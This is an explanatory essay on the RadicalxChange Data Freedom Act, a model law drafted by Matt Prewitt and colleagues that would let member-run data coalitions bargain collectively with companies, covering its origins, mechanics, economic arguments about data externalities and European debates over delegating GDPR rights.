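# Matt Prewitt and the RadicalxChange Data Freedom Act

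## Who proposed the Data Freedom Act, and why

The Data Freedom Act is a model law, written for legislatures to adopt, on how companies may use data about people. It would create data coalitions, member-run organisations that must act in their members' interest, and require large companies to bargain with the coalitions over the use of members' data. Matt Prewitt, an American lawyer, drafted it with colleagues and volunteers at the RadicalxChange Foundation, a nonprofit. So far no legislature has enacted it.

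No bill appears to have taken up the proposal. On its project page, *The Data Freedom Act*, RadicalxChange claims to have influenced the European Union's Data Union Strategy and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, but it offers no evidence of this and lists no bill that would set up coalitions. Both examples are also quite different from the Act. The senators' bill would let people sue AI companies that use their creative work without permission, and the "union" in the European strategy's name means a common European market in data, not an association of members. In the policy brief *Toward Associational Data Rights*, Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues (2026) observed that neither federal nor state law in the US treats data as something people produce together and should therefore govern together.

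Prewitt came to the subject from litigation. According to Sutter Health's short biography *Matthew Prewitt*, he has degrees in economics from Brown University and law from the University of Michigan, and he clerked for the federal district court in the Southern District of New York. RadicalxChange's *Matt Prewitt* describes him as a former litigator who represented plaintiffs suing companies in antitrust and consumer class actions. A class action joins many small claims, few of them worth a lawsuit alone, into one case with one set of lawyers. A data coalition would similarly let many people negotiate as a group.

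He then became president of RadicalxChange, which dates its founding to 2018 and works on new systems of voting, property and money. Harvard's *E. Glen Weyl* lists Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, as the founder, while the editor's note to the 2026 brief calls Prewitt a co-founder. The Act grew out of an argument that Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had been making about who should profit from data.

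### The legal terms

A data coalition is one kind of data intermediary, an organisation that stands between the people the data is about and those who want to use it. Some intermediaries already exist on a small scale. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) gives the example of Driver's Seat Cooperative, in which ride-hailing drivers share a dataset. The European Union set rules for intermediaries in its Data Governance Act of 2022, which *Data protection beyond data rights* describes as the first legislation to enable third parties to govern data.

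An intermediary can exploit the people it represents, so the drafters placed coalitions under fiduciary duties. These are legal duties to act loyally and carefully in the interest of those people, like the duties financial advisers and accountants owe their clients. The Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme on a related kind of intermediary, told European regulators that trustees owe "undivided loyalty" to a trust's beneficiaries and that a court can step in if they fail (DTI, 2021). In *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, Prewitt compared coalitions to credit unions and old-fashioned mutual insurers, which their customers own.

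The coalitions' main tool would be collective bargaining, negotiating one set of terms for all their members as trade unions do. This works because the members can withdraw together. An internet platform loses almost nothing when one user refuses its terms of service, but it would lose a lot if several million refused at once.

Existing law mostly relies on individual data rights instead. The best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. Under the GDPR, a person can obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, have errors corrected, have the data erased in certain circumstances, move it to another service in a usable format, and object to some uses. An organisation also needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, before it processes personal data. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA),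 in effect since January 2020, gives Californians a narrower set of rights. They can find out what personal information a business has collected about them, ask the business to delete it, and tell the business to stop selling it. Later amendments let them correct errors and restrict the use of sensitive information. The CCPA relies more on opting out than the GDPR does, so a business may generally sell an adult's information until that person objects.

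Both laws give these rights to individuals, who must each decide whether to use them and then deal with the company. Prewitt and his co-authors wanted to let people hand these rights to a coalition, which would exercise them for many members at once.

### From micropayments to data labour

The thinking behind the Act began with Lanier's economic argument in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that the internet was hollowing out the middle class. He argued that people gave away valuable information in exchange for free services, while the wealth it produced went to the owners of the largest computers, which he called "siren servers" after the sirens of Greek myth. He proposed making each person the commercial owner of any data measured from their condition or behaviour, and paying them a very small sum whenever someone used it. In Nieman Lab's interview *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle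 class on micropayments* (2013), he described the result as a freelance economy in which people would earn "not just income but also wealth".

Five years later, Weyl and others developed an economic theory for the idea and a political vocabulary to describe it. Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner argued in a chapter of *Radical Markets* (2018) that users do productive work when they generate data and that nobody pays them properly for it. They likened this to the long neglect of women's work in the home. In the same year, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), a five-page paper whose co-authors included Lanier and Weyl, proposed that society treat data "at least partially" as labour. Data was usually treated as capital belonging to the company that had collected it.

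The economic argument rests on monopsony, a market dominated by one buyer or a few. A large buyer that wants more of something usually has to offer a higher price to existing suppliers as well as new ones. Buying more therefore raises the cost of what it already buys, so it profits by buying less and paying less. Lanier and Weyl applied this to the large platforms in *Should we treat data as labor?*, a summary of the paper for the Brookings Institution. Network effects, by which a service becomes more useful as more people join it, leave users few places to go. The platforms can then take data in return for free services and never develop a market that would pay for better data. On this account the arrangement is inefficient as well as unfair, since people who earn nothing from their data have no reason to improve it. The paper supported the point with estimates from data within Microsoft,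 where some of its authors worked.

Lanier and Weyl thought the arrangement had lasted because of history and entrenched interests. In their account, the early internet's builders wanted information to be free, companies learned to profit from that, and by then almost anyone who abandoned the system on their own stood to lose. To give users more power, they looked to competition, to regulation that would shift ownership of data to users and possibly set a minimum "data wage", and to "data labor unions", which could call strikes and certify the quality of members' data.

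The comparison with labour is more convincing about bargaining than about effort. The user of a dominant platform resembles a worker in a town with one employer, because each contribution is worth little on its own, each contributor is replaceable, and the company sets the terms. But tagging a friend in a photograph or telling a voice assistant to skip a song, two of Lanier and Weyl's own examples, hardly feels like work, and many people would find it odd to expect a wage for it. A reader can accept the case for something like a union because of users' weak bargaining position, without thinking of platform use as a job.

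Also in 2018, Lanier and Weyl proposed intermediaries that would negotiate for groups of people. Their Harvard Business Review article, *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, called them "mediators of individual data". The data coalition is recognisably descended from this idea. In *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, Henderson and Prewitt (2023) traced the Data Freedom Act back to Lanier's book through the 2018 calls for data labour and data intermediaries.

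### Drafting the Act

More than 20 volunteers helped draft the Act. Stanford HAI names Prewitt and Weyl among the writers of the initial draft, and reports that the economist Divya Siddarth and her colleagues circulated it to legislators and policymakers in the EU and the United States. The Act's term is "data coalition", but Siddarth, a researcher at both Microsoft and RadicalxChange, used "data cooperatives" for much the same bodies, and the foundation sometimes writes "data unions".

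The foundation has given two dates for the work. Erichsen and Prewitt (2020) wrote in *Solving the Social Dilemma* that RadicalxChange "sketched a legislative concept" in 2019. Henderson and Prewitt say the foundation released the Act in 2020, and RadicalxChange's *A Comment on the Data Act, Europe's Bold Proposal for IoT Regulation* refers to "our 2020 paper". Most likely, the group worked out the concept in 2019 and published the text the following year.

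Erichsen and Prewitt explained the Act's purpose to a general audience in November 2020, using *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about manipulation on social networks, as their starting point. They argued that the law gave nearly all power over data to the few companies that collected the most of it, and that the manipulation was a symptom of this. They expected artificial intelligence to worsen the imbalance because it depended on information that billions of people had supplied. They did not trust regulators to decide in detail what companies could do with data, because people want very different things. Some would share their data widely or sell it, others would keep it private, and most have half-formed views that vary with the situation. They also rejected complete individual control, because one person's data is nearly always someone else's as well. They proposed collective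 bargaining as a middle course between detailed regulation and individual control.

Prewitt wrote his essay as a look back from an imagined 2022 in which legislatures had already passed such a law, and he used the history of printing to argue for it. The printing press multiplied a writer's possible readers, but it also moved power to the people who could afford presses. They could flood the market with a successful text and leave its author with neither money nor credit. The British Parliament responded in 1710 with the first copyright act. Prewitt concluded that a powerful new technology for processing information upsets the balance between the people who produce information, those who own the machines, and the state, and that new law has to restore it. This precedent supports legislation in general better than it supports coalitions in particular, because copyright is an individual property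 right, which Prewitt thought was the wrong instrument for data. He acknowledged that a book has, at least in theory, a solitary author, whereas a large dataset comes from everybody.

He was firmer on why the project needed a statute and could not simply be a new business or a movement. He argued that without a legal duty to negotiate, companies would bypass the coalitions and collect data from whoever would sell it most cheaply. Experience since then is consistent with this. Henderson and Prewitt reported in 2023 that data coalitions had "struggled to gain momentum" without comprehensive support from policy, but neither was a disinterested observer, and a lack of public demand would have produced the same result.

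### Payment or shared control

The foundation has not settled on one account of the proposal's purpose. On its project page, RadicalxChange presents data as "a form of digital labor". It aims mainly to reduce economic inequality by giving ordinary people a new source of income, with technology companies as buyers. In his essay, Prewitt instead argued that data "cannot be owned, but must be governed", and that decisions about it should be more like votes than spending. He imagined that in 2022 some people would join coalitions to protect their privacy and others to support research or stop social media from damaging democracy, and he listed coalitions that earn revenue for their members last.

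The two aims are compatible up to a point. Trade unions bargain over safety and hours as well as wages, and *Data Dignity*, the RadicalxChange foundation's page on the wider concept, calls for people to make joint decisions about their data and negotiate "appropriate compensation". The project page also mentions giving people a voice as well as an income. But the aims conflict over particular data. Henderson and Prewitt pointed out that the information easiest to use against the public, such as a person's location in real time, often commands the highest price. A coalition that measured its success by members' income would have good reason to sell that information, while one that put the sale to a vote might well refuse and earn nothing from it.

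The proposals that led to the Act also differ on ownership. Lanier's 2013 proposal for payments assumed that each person owned their data, and in 2018 he and Weyl still wanted regulation to shift ownership to users. By August 2021 Weyl had joined Prewitt in signing RadicalxChange's *A Letter on Data Governance and Democracy* (2021), which called for data governance to "transcend individual data ownership". The foundation has since returned to payment, perhaps because it is easier to explain to a public worried about its jobs. Its project page cites the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which dates from 2025, and emphasizes the use of people's data to train AI.

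Prewitt's answer to the conflict, so far as he gave one, was to let people who want money and people who want privacy join different coalitions. That works only where their data can be separated. A coalition that sells its members' emails or genetic records also sells information about their correspondents and cousins, some of whom will have joined another coalition to keep that information private. Henderson and Prewitt conceded that coalitions would harm one another in this way, and concluded that the coalitions would need a common regulator.

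## How a data coalition would work

Henderson and Prewitt (2023), in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, called the Data Freedom Act "an outline of a regulatory framework". Prewitt's essay for the magazine Noema gives a fuller picture of coalitions in daily use. He set it in an imagined future, so its scenes show how he hoped coalitions would behave, rather than what the draft provides.

### Joining, voting and bargaining

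A person would start by choosing a coalition. Coalitions would differ in their aims and the kinds of data they handled. According to Henderson and Prewitt, each would need to define its mission and how it would trade off privacy, income and control over later uses. People could belong to several coalitions at once, for example trusting one with their health records and another with their location.

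Prewitt admitted that choosing a coalition would take "a fair bit of engagement". Most people already accept terms of service without reading them, and they may not want to compare the policies of rival coalitions either. Prewitt thought that any coalition would leave people better off than they had been without one. But a coalition could license data that a member wanted to keep private, or cut the member off from a useful service, so his answer depends on regulators keeping the worst coalitions out.

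Members would run the coalition by voting, either directly or through delegates. Prewitt gave the example of a new productivity app that collects a lot of data. Its first users gain an advantage at work, others feel pressure to follow, and together they reveal information about many people who never signed up. Those people then see how little privacy they have left to defend, and sign up too. A coalition's members could instead decide together whether the app's spread would do them more good than harm. Those who lost the vote could accept the result or move to another coalition.

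It is less clear how often members would vote. RadicalxChange's *The maturation of privacy enhancing technologies*, which summarizes a discussion among people who work on data governance, says that the amount of participation would depend on context. Coalitions would need some discretion to consult their members without overburdening them. A coalition with several million members and contracts with hundreds of companies could hardly put every contract to a vote. Most members would probably leave the details to delegates or staff and judge them by the results.

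Those representatives would then negotiate with companies. On its project page, RadicalxChange says coalitions would bargain over terms, conditions and payment, and would manage, price and license their members' data. Siddarth's account for Stanford HAI added limits on who could view, store, use or buy the data. A coalition might, for example, let a company use members' locations to improve its maps but forbid it to pass them to a data broker. Siddarth also thought members could receive benefits other than cash, such as access or services in kind.

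The coalition would have to divide any money it received. This is hard to do fairly because most of the value appears only when many people's records are combined. Equal shares would be simple, but someone who contributed almost nothing would get as much as someone who contributed years of detailed health data. Siddarth listed pricing, and ways to collect and distribute the money, among the problems that supporters still had to solve.

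### Strikes and their costs

The company could use the data only if the talks succeeded, and then on the agreed terms. If they failed, members could also lose the company's service. Prewitt gave the example of Slack, the workplace messaging service, which members couldn't use if their coalition failed to agree terms with it. He did not explain why, but a messaging service can hardly work without handling its users' messages.

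Prewitt called this kind of collective withdrawal a "strike", and he expected the threat of one to provide most of a coalition's bargaining power. Rivals could win over the coalition's members by agreeing to terms the company had refused. He also expected companies to put more effort into making their services work with one another, and less into locking users in.

A strike could seriously harm some members, though. Someone whose employer runs on Slack can't stop using it just because their coalition voted to strike. Their colleagues might belong to other coalitions that had already reached a deal, so they could be the only person missing from the team's conversations. A coalition's members might be spread across thousands of workplaces, so they wouldn't walk out together as factory workers do. Prewitt acknowledged that people would worry about losing services. He answered that competition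 would produce alternatives, and that members who disliked their coalition's decisions could leave it. But he offered the alternatives as part of an imagined future, without evidence that they would appear. They are least likely to appear when the strike is against a dominant network, which is where a strike matters most.

Strikes would also put less pressure on companies that already had the data. When a coalition shares data by ordinary means, it hands over a copy and loses all control over what happens next, as RadicalxChange acknowledged in its summary of the discussion in *A Conversation about the Delegability of Data Rights* (Gilman, Prewitt and colleagues, 2021). Newer privacy tools can let a company run specific queries on a dataset without receiving a copy, but the answers alone may give the company what it needs. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, pointed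 out in the discussion that once someone has gained an insight from the data, it no longer matters if everyone leaves.

A coalition's power would come mostly from new data. Henderson and Prewitt wrote that companies would need coalitions to get the "best recent data" for tasks such as targeted advertising and training AI. If a coalition withheld its members' data, a company that sells live traffic reports would be affected within hours, while one that had already trained a model on ten years of people's posts might not be affected for a long time.

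### What the law would have to guarantee

In his essay, Prewitt wrote that data coalitions can succeed only if the law requires companies to deal with them, lets people delegate their data rights to them for a time, and imposes special regulations to keep them independent and loyal to their members.

Companies must be required to deal with the coalitions, because otherwise they would bypass them. At the discussion that RadicalxChange summarised, Prewitt said that regulation should put coalitions "at the top of the data funnel", so that a company could reach the data only through them. Weyl described to Gilman and colleagues what could happen if a coalition bargained for its members but each member could still give their own data to someone else. A buyer could invite bids, find the people willing to sell most cheaply, and use their data to learn about their friends as well. The members who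 held out for better terms would get neither the money nor the privacy.

A data coalition would have more power than the trade unions it is compared to. An American employer has to bargain with a recognised union, but it does not have to agree to anything, and it can try to keep operating during a strike. In Prewitt's essay, a company needs an agreement with the coalition to obtain the right to use the data, so the coalition in effect holds a veto. Prewitt did not say who would step in if a coalition refused reasonable terms, or if its demands shut down a service that most of its members wanted.

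People must be able to delegate their rights because a strike needs members who are bound by the same decision. If members could not hand over their individual rights under laws like the GDPR, a company could end a strike by offering each of them a small reward for consenting alone. In the discussion with Gilman and colleagues, Prewitt called this tempting people to "cross the picket line". He had seen something similar among his own friends. An overwhelming majority wanted to move a group chat from WhatsApp to Signal, but they stayed on WhatsApp rather than leave a few holdouts behind.

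Prewitt compared a ban on delegation to American "right to work" laws, which he regards as a means of weakening unions. A ban would do more harm than this comparison suggests. Right-to-work laws let workers refuse to pay fees to the union that represents them, but the union still bargains for everyone in the workplace, whereas a coalition without delegated rights would have nothing to bargain with.

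The delegation would have to be temporary, or the coalition could exploit its own members. Nils Gilman of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, compared the delegation to a professional athlete's contract. A team needs its players to stay long enough to play well together, but they can join a rival when the contract ends. Prewitt agreed with Gilman and colleagues that the length of the delegation was the main thing to get right, but he did not suggest one. He also wanted to stop coalitions from giving up their members' interests in the data altogether, so a coalition could license the data for a particular use but not sell it outright.

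Some participants in that discussion doubted that delegation was always necessary. Jef Ausloos, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Gilman and colleagues about people who suspected a German credit-rating agency of discrimination. They each used the GDPR to obtain their own data, then pooled it to prove their case. Nobody had to hand over any rights for a fixed period. Sylvie Delacroix, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, asked whether data cooperatives needed strong mandates. Their doubts are convincing for investigations and research, which can succeed with whatever data people volunteer, but a strike fails if enough members give in. Whether European law would allow this kind of delegation is also disputed.

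Finally, special regulations must keep coalitions independent and loyal to their members. Prewitt wanted coalitions to be wholly independent of businesses that exploit data in the usual way. Without that rule, a platform could set up its own coalition, enrol users when they opened an account, and then negotiate with itself. American employers set up company unions in much the same way until Congress banned the practice in 1935. Even formal independence might not be enough, because a coalition that earned nearly all its income from one buyer would find it hard to threaten that buyer with a strike.

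Fiduciary duties are meant to keep a coalition's leaders honest. A duty of loyalty would forbid its negotiators from taking a job or a payment from the company they were negotiating with. A duty of care would require them to find out how a buyer planned to use the data before licensing it. These duties are easiest to apply when all the members want the same thing. In a coalition of several million people, some members will want a higher price and others stricter privacy, and a general duty of loyalty is no guide to choosing between them. The coalition would have to settle that by vote or in its founding mission.

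Erichsen and Prewitt conceded that bargaining bodies, like governments, can be corrupted and would need close monitoring, but they did not say who should do it. RadicalxChange's project page gives "government bodies" the job of setting rights, responsibilities and market structures, but does not name an agency either. Members could vote bad leaders out or leave, but first they would have to notice that something was wrong. Few people can tell whether a company has used their location data as the contract allows, so outside audits would matter more than elections in catching a captured coalition.

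Holding leaders to account also conflicts with winning strikes. If members can leave at any time, the leaders have to keep them happy, but a company can win members over one by one during a dispute. Requiring members to stay for two years lets the coalition hold out for longer, but it also lets bad leaders stay in charge for longer. The Data Freedom Act proposes a fixed period followed by a free choice, which is a reasonable compromise but doesn't remove the conflict.

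### When several coalitions share the same data

Prewitt wanted coalitions to bargain over three kinds of information. The law already recognised people's interests in personal information, such as medical histories, and in intellectual property, such as copyrights. It had mostly ignored the third kind, which he called "data exhaust", the traces people leave as they move around and use services. Companies used these traces to predict and influence people's behaviour and to train algorithms that could imitate their intellectual work.

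Prewitt imagined someone walking past a branch of CVS, the American pharmacy chain, while a sensor records that an unidentified person went by. That person's coalition, "alongside others", would negotiate how CVS could use even this one record. The GDPR would not normally cover the record because the law applies only to data about identifiable people.

The example also shows how hard such broad coverage would be. Prewitt's law applies to data about people who have joined a coalition, but CVS does not know who walked past. It could find out by identifying everyone on the pavement, which would be much worse for privacy than counting them. The phrase "alongside others" suggests a better solution, in which all the coalitions with members in the area negotiate together over the whole stream of data. But they would then set terms for passers-by who had joined no coalition. Prewitt did not explain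 how CVS would know which coalitions to negotiate with, or what would happen if they disagreed.

Such disagreements would be common, because much data describes members of more than one coalition. *Data Unions*, a note in the California Law Review that proposes similar bodies, gives the example of two neighbours who live similar lives. One belongs to a union that releases location data freely, and the other to a union that restricts it. A company can use the first neighbour's movements to profile the second, whose union then gives them little protection.

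Henderson and Prewitt used a genetic test from 23andMe to show why no single coalition could settle these questions well. The test is good for a customer curious about their ancestry, but may be bad for relatives who want to keep that ancestry private. It may also help medical researchers, and so benefit patients the customer will never meet, but insurers could use the same research to discriminate against people at risk of disease. Whether the test seems good or bad can therefore change as more people are considered. A coalition would be well placed to judge the effects on its own members, but not on everyone else. Henderson and Prewitt thought that better methods of voting and deliberation could help coalitions reach some agreement, but would not remove the need for a common regulator.

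According to Henderson and Prewitt, the Data Freedom Act would help with mediation, auditing and accounting, and profit-sharing between coalitions. They did not describe the procedures, but the example of the two neighbours suggests what each would do. Mediation would give the stricter coalition somewhere to take its complaint. Audits would show what the other coalition had released, to whom, and how much it had earned. Profit-sharing would give the stricter coalition part of those earnings, because the data was also about its members. RadicalxChange likewise called for regulation that would let coalitions make claims on one another.

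These remedies suit disputes about money better than disputes about privacy. A share of the profits fairly compensates someone who would have sold the data anyway, but it does little for someone who wanted nobody to have it. Mediation might also come too late, since a company that has learned where someone lives can't be made to forget it. To protect the stricter coalition, a regulator would need the power to stop a sale before it happened. Dividing the profits would also be difficult, because someone would have to work out how much of a dataset's value came from what it revealed about the other coalition's members. RadicalxChange said that how coalitions could best work together was an open question. Henderson and Prewitt later proposed that neutral third parties, called escrow agents, take on some of the judging.

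Without a strong regulator, coalitions could end up in the same race to the bottom as individuals. If a strict coalition expects another to sell the data anyway, it gains little by refusing, and its members lose the income. For location data, *Data Unions* proposes organising by place instead. Everyone in a neighbourhood, city or state would belong to the same union and follow the same policy. Local unions would fit inside regional and national ones, so that a small town did not have to bargain alone. This would solve the neighbours' problem, but it would remove the free choice that Prewitt relied on to keep coalitions honest. A resident who disliked the policy would have to win the next vote or move house. Organising by place would also do less for emails and genetic records, because people's correspondents and cousins often live elsewhere.

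### People outside the coalitions

Members' data would also reveal things about people who never join a coalition. An American trade union has a legal duty to represent every worker in the group it bargains for, including nonmembers, but Prewitt's coalitions would owe duties only to their members. Coalition leaders might sell data that exposed nonmembers, and their fiduciary duty would give them no reason not to.

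Prewitt answered mostly on moral grounds, arguing that people have a responsibility to consider others when they decide what to do with information, and that voting in a coalition would help them do so. But he gave non-members no vote and no way to complain. Henderson and Prewitt wanted coalitions to be accountable to one another, which would help members of other coalitions but not people who belonged to none.

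Non-members could also weaken the coalitions. Companies already collect a good deal of data about people who have no agreement with them. *Data Unions* cites Facebook and Twitter, which gathered data about people without accounts when they visited pages carrying the companies' links or buttons. If a coalition went on strike, a company could study non-members of the same age, income and neighbourhood, and use what it learned to make predictions about the coalition's members without any data from them. This would be harder if a coalition had many millions of members, as Prewitt imagined some quickly would. But a company can often learn a lot about a population from a fairly small sample, so even a very large coalition might not be able to withhold enough data to prevent this.

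## Why the Act prefers shared decisions to individual data rights

The RadicalxChange Data Freedom Act argues that individual rights suit data badly because so little of it concerns one person alone. Companies can learn about one person from another person's data, which is the paper's main reason for proposing coalitions but also makes them hard to run.

### Data about several people

Erichsen and Prewitt started with the example of email. Suppose two friends have written to each other for years, and each has a copy of every message. If one has total control over her data, she can show the messages to anyone, so her friend lacks total control over his. Better laws or technology couldn't give it to both of them, so Erichsen and Prewitt called total individual control "impossible".

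Erichsen and Prewitt argued that if emails stopped being personal data once they were sent, very little would count as personal. A genome contains information about parents and cousins, and people's tastes resemble those of the friends who influenced them. Even a shopping list can show that a household has a new baby or that someone in it has diabetes.

In the March 2021 discussion with Gilman and colleagues, Weyl went further and doubted that any information belongs to one person. He cited Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a purely private language. He said that even a secret usually belongs to a group, and gave the example of an affair, which both people involved know about.

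Two participants tested this claim with harder cases. Jennifer Lyn Morone, then chief executive of RadicalxChange, asked about her heart rate on a run. Weyl replied that the tracker recording it was in effect a doctor listening to her heart. But this only shows that someone else handles the data, which is still about her. He could have said that heart-rate records from many runners help an insurer estimate the health of similar people who never wore a tracker.

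Gilman asked about crop sensors, whose readings don't describe any person. Weyl drew on John Locke's theory that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. He argued that the farmer who installs the sensors has a claim to the readings, but so does the society that makes them meaningful. This argument may justify sharing the profits, but it would apply to almost any property, and it gives nobody a privacy interest in the crops. The argument for shared decisions is much stronger for messages, genes and locations.

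The argument against total individual control is a weaker objection to existing law than it might seem, because the GDPR never promised such control. A person's right to a copy of their data, for example, already gives way when the copy would harm someone else's rights. A case against these limited rights would also need to show that people who use them sensibly can still end up worse off together. Viljoen, a legal scholar, made a related argument in the Yale Law Journal that individual rights cannot represent the effects of data on whole populations.

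### Counting everyone a disclosure affects

An externality, in economics, is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. RadicalxChange calls the effects of one person's disclosure on others "disclosure externalities".

These effects can be good or bad. In the 23andMe example, the genetic test seems good when only the customer is considered, bad when relatives are included, good again when patients are added, and bad again when people whom insurers might reject are added. Henderson and Prewitt gave no figures, so we can't tell from the example whether the test does more good than harm. But it shows that a customer who thinks only of their own family could easily misjudge this.

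The example became more pressing when 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025. The businessman Frank McCourt, who campaigns for people to control their data, warned that the DNA of 15 million customers could reach data brokers (McCourt (2025), in *23andMe and Your Data*). A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder eventually bought the company. Customers could ask 23andMe to delete their data, but their cousins had no right to demand that deletion.

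A coalition that always refused to share data would also be making a mistake, because withholding data can hurt people. Prewitt's example was refusing to take part in contact tracing during an epidemic. Henderson and Prewitt described hospitals that together hold billions of mammograms but cannot pool them without compromising patients' privacy. The largest datasets available for training software to detect breast cancer had only 3 to 5 million images.

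Market prices are a poor guide to which disclosures are worthwhile. Henderson and Prewitt imagined someone selling the location of an oasis. A lost hiker needs it most, but a buyer who plans to fence off the water and charge for it may well pay more.

### The race to the bottom

An example with invented numbers shows how individual choices can go wrong. Ten people would each lose $10 if a company learned everything about them. Because they are alike, each time one of them sells their data, the company also learns a tenth of what there is to know about each of the others.

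The first person has $10 of privacy to lose and sells their data for $10. The second has already lost $1 of privacy through that sale, so they accept $9. The third accepts $8, and so on down to the tenth, who accepts $1. The company pays a total of $55 for data worth $70 to it, a profit of $15. The ten people lose a total of $100 of privacy, so they are $45 worse off after being paid.

Each seller accepted a price that covered what they still had to lose, but nobody paid for what the earlier sales had revealed. The first seller broke even and the last lost $9, so people have a reason to sell early. A coalition of all ten would refuse anything below $100, and the company would not offer more than $70, so the data would stay private. If another buyer valued the data at $120, the coalition could sell it for between $100 and $120.

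Sellers do even worse if they anticipate that others will sell. If the first person expects the other nine to sell whatever happens, that person has only $1 of privacy left to protect. If all ten think this way, the company can buy everyone's data for $10.

This second version is close to the model that Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, used to study data markets. A platform offers each user a price, and each user decides whether to sell. The model measures leaked information by how much the data reduces the platform's error in predicting that user. A seller's price is then:

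price = value of privacy × (information leaked if the user sells − information leaked if the user does not)

This calculation holds everyone else's choices fixed. When more of the others sell their data, the platform already knows more about the user, so the difference in brackets shrinks and the price falls.

The effect can be large. In an example with two users who are almost perfectly alike, the platform pays about a third less for both users' data than it would for one user's alone. Both users may sell even if they value their privacy at nearly four times what the information is worth to the platform.

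The market does not always fail, though. When all users are the same and value their privacy less than the platform values their information, selling is efficient, although the platform may keep most of the gain. When they value privacy highly enough, nobody sells. Losses occur when the value of privacy falls between these two levels, as in the invented example, where ten people each value their privacy at $10 and their data is worth $7 to the company.

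Acemoglu and colleagues found a more serious problem when people value privacy differently. Those who care little about it sell their data, which exposes others who care a great deal. Even fairly weak links between the two groups can make the market harmful enough that closing it would be an improvement. Competition between platforms does not solve this and can make it worse.

Voting does not necessarily solve this problem either. Suppose a company offers a ten-member coalition $70 for its data, to be shared equally. Before counting the payment, nine members would lose only $5 each from the deal, while the tenth, who is hiding from a violent former partner, would lose $100. After the payment, the nine gain $2 each and the tenth loses $93. If the majority decides, the coalition will accept the offer even though its members' losses total $145, more than twice what the company pays them.

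Acemoglu and colleagues proposed a different kind of intermediary, which would transform each person's data to remove what it reveals about others before passing it on. This could protect the tenth member however the others voted, but it would not give users a vote or a union to bargain for them. The model therefore supports Prewitt's account of the problem more than his solution.

A coalition would also need nearly everyone to join. If only five of the ten did, the company could buy the other five people's data for $10, $9, $8, $7 and $6, or $40 in all. That data would be worth $52.50 to the company if its benefit is proportional to what it learns. The company would also learn half of what there is to know about the coalition's members without paying them.

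In their tutorial *Data Externalities*, Bergemann and Wang (2021) described collective bargaining as a way of "internalizing the externality", which means that the people a decision harms take part in making it. They also warned that differences among consumers could make the gains hard to share, that dividing consumers into groups could weaken their bargaining power, and that intermediaries could become monopolists themselves.

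### Open data, regulators and copyright

Prewitt thought that publishing data on the grounds that it concerns everyone would help the richest technology companies most, since they are best able to extract value from whatever is freely available. Henderson and Prewitt added that published information loses the context in which people shared it. For instance, a few seconds of someone's recorded voice can be enough for a scammer to imitate them.

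Prewitt made the claim about open data in general, but his argument works best for data about people. He gives good reasons not to publish people's messages or medical records. The same reasons are less persuasive for maps and weather records, which have helped small companies and researchers who could never have bought them.

Erichsen and Prewitt object to detailed state regulation because people want very different things. This is a fair argument against one rulebook for every use of data, but a regulator can ban the sale of people's live locations to stalkers without knowing how everyone feels about targeted advertising. The coalitions would also need a regulator themselves.

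In Prewitt's history of printing, governments responded to the press with both harsh censorship and copyright. Sweden, the United States and other countries rolled back censorship in the eighteenth century, while copyright survived and, in his view, mostly did well. He took this as a reason to strengthen the people who produce information instead of having the state control what others do with it.

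But he admitted that media companies had shaped copyright to serve their own interests, partly by getting its term extended to more than a century in most cases. Authors can sell their copyrights outright, so a law meant to protect them from publishers can end up protecting publishers. The same could happen with coalitions if they bought their members' rights and resold them. The terms on which people hand over their rights are therefore especially important.

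### Whether people can delegate their rights

The 2021 discussion took place while the European Union was considering a ban on delegating data rights. The European Commission's draft Data Governance Act, published in November 2020, stated in recital 24, an introductory paragraph explaining the law's purpose, that only individuals could exercise their GDPR rights and that they could not delegate them to a data cooperative. RadicalxChange objected to such bans in its open letter later that year.

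Lawrence told Gilman and colleagues that he was unsure what the recital meant. He would welcome a rule that stopped people from permanently giving up their rights, but he thought a complete ban could make collective action impossible. Delacroix had discussed the recital with Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the Commission. Nemitz told her that even its drafters thought the wording was too broad because it treated all data rights alike, and that their real concern was consent.

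This distinction helps explain why the participants disagreed. An intermediary that requests a copy of someone's data does little to limit their freedom, and Ausloos's credit-agency case needed only such requests. Delacroix doubted that cooperatives needed strong mandates, but still thought it would help if people could delegate the right to erasure. Prewitt's comparison with "right to work" laws concerned consent, the right that worried the Commission most. It was also the right a coalition most needed, because a company can break a strike by persuading members to consent one at a time.

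The right to data portability could also undermine a coalition. A member who kept this right could take data about their friends out of a platform along with their own. Weyl was referring to portability when he warned that a buyer could seek out the people willing to sell for the least.

Some privacy tools may make longer mandates more useful. Siddarth gave the example of federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on people's devices. Since an intermediary has no central copy to return to, it needs people's continued cooperation. Delacroix agreed that the length of a mandate matters more when nobody has collected the data centrally.

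Prewitt answers that delegation should be temporary and never a full transfer. This rule would avoid the permanent surrender that Lawrence feared, and it is stricter than copyright law in this respect. A coalition could still hold members to a collective decision that some of them later regretted.

In the final Act of 2022, the European Union dropped the ban. Recital 31 describes GDPR rights as personal rights that people cannot waive, and recital 30 envisages intermediaries helping people exercise them, including by giving and withdrawing consent. A cooperative may negotiate terms before its members consent to the use of their personal data. But members still decide for themselves whether to consent, so a cooperative could call a strike but could not make them take part.

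Henderson and Prewitt complained that the Act treats intermediaries as marketplaces rather than fiduciaries. That is a little unfair, since recital 33 calls for intermediaries between individuals and companies to owe the individuals a fiduciary duty. But they were right that the Act leaves decisions with individuals. It also doesn't require companies to bargain with cooperatives.

British legislators have considered a more explicit right to delegate. An amendment by Kidron and Clement-Jones, in *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, would have let people appoint a "data community" to exercise their rights for a chosen purpose and period. But they could have withdrawn all or part of the mandate at any time, so the community could not have kept its members in a strike either.

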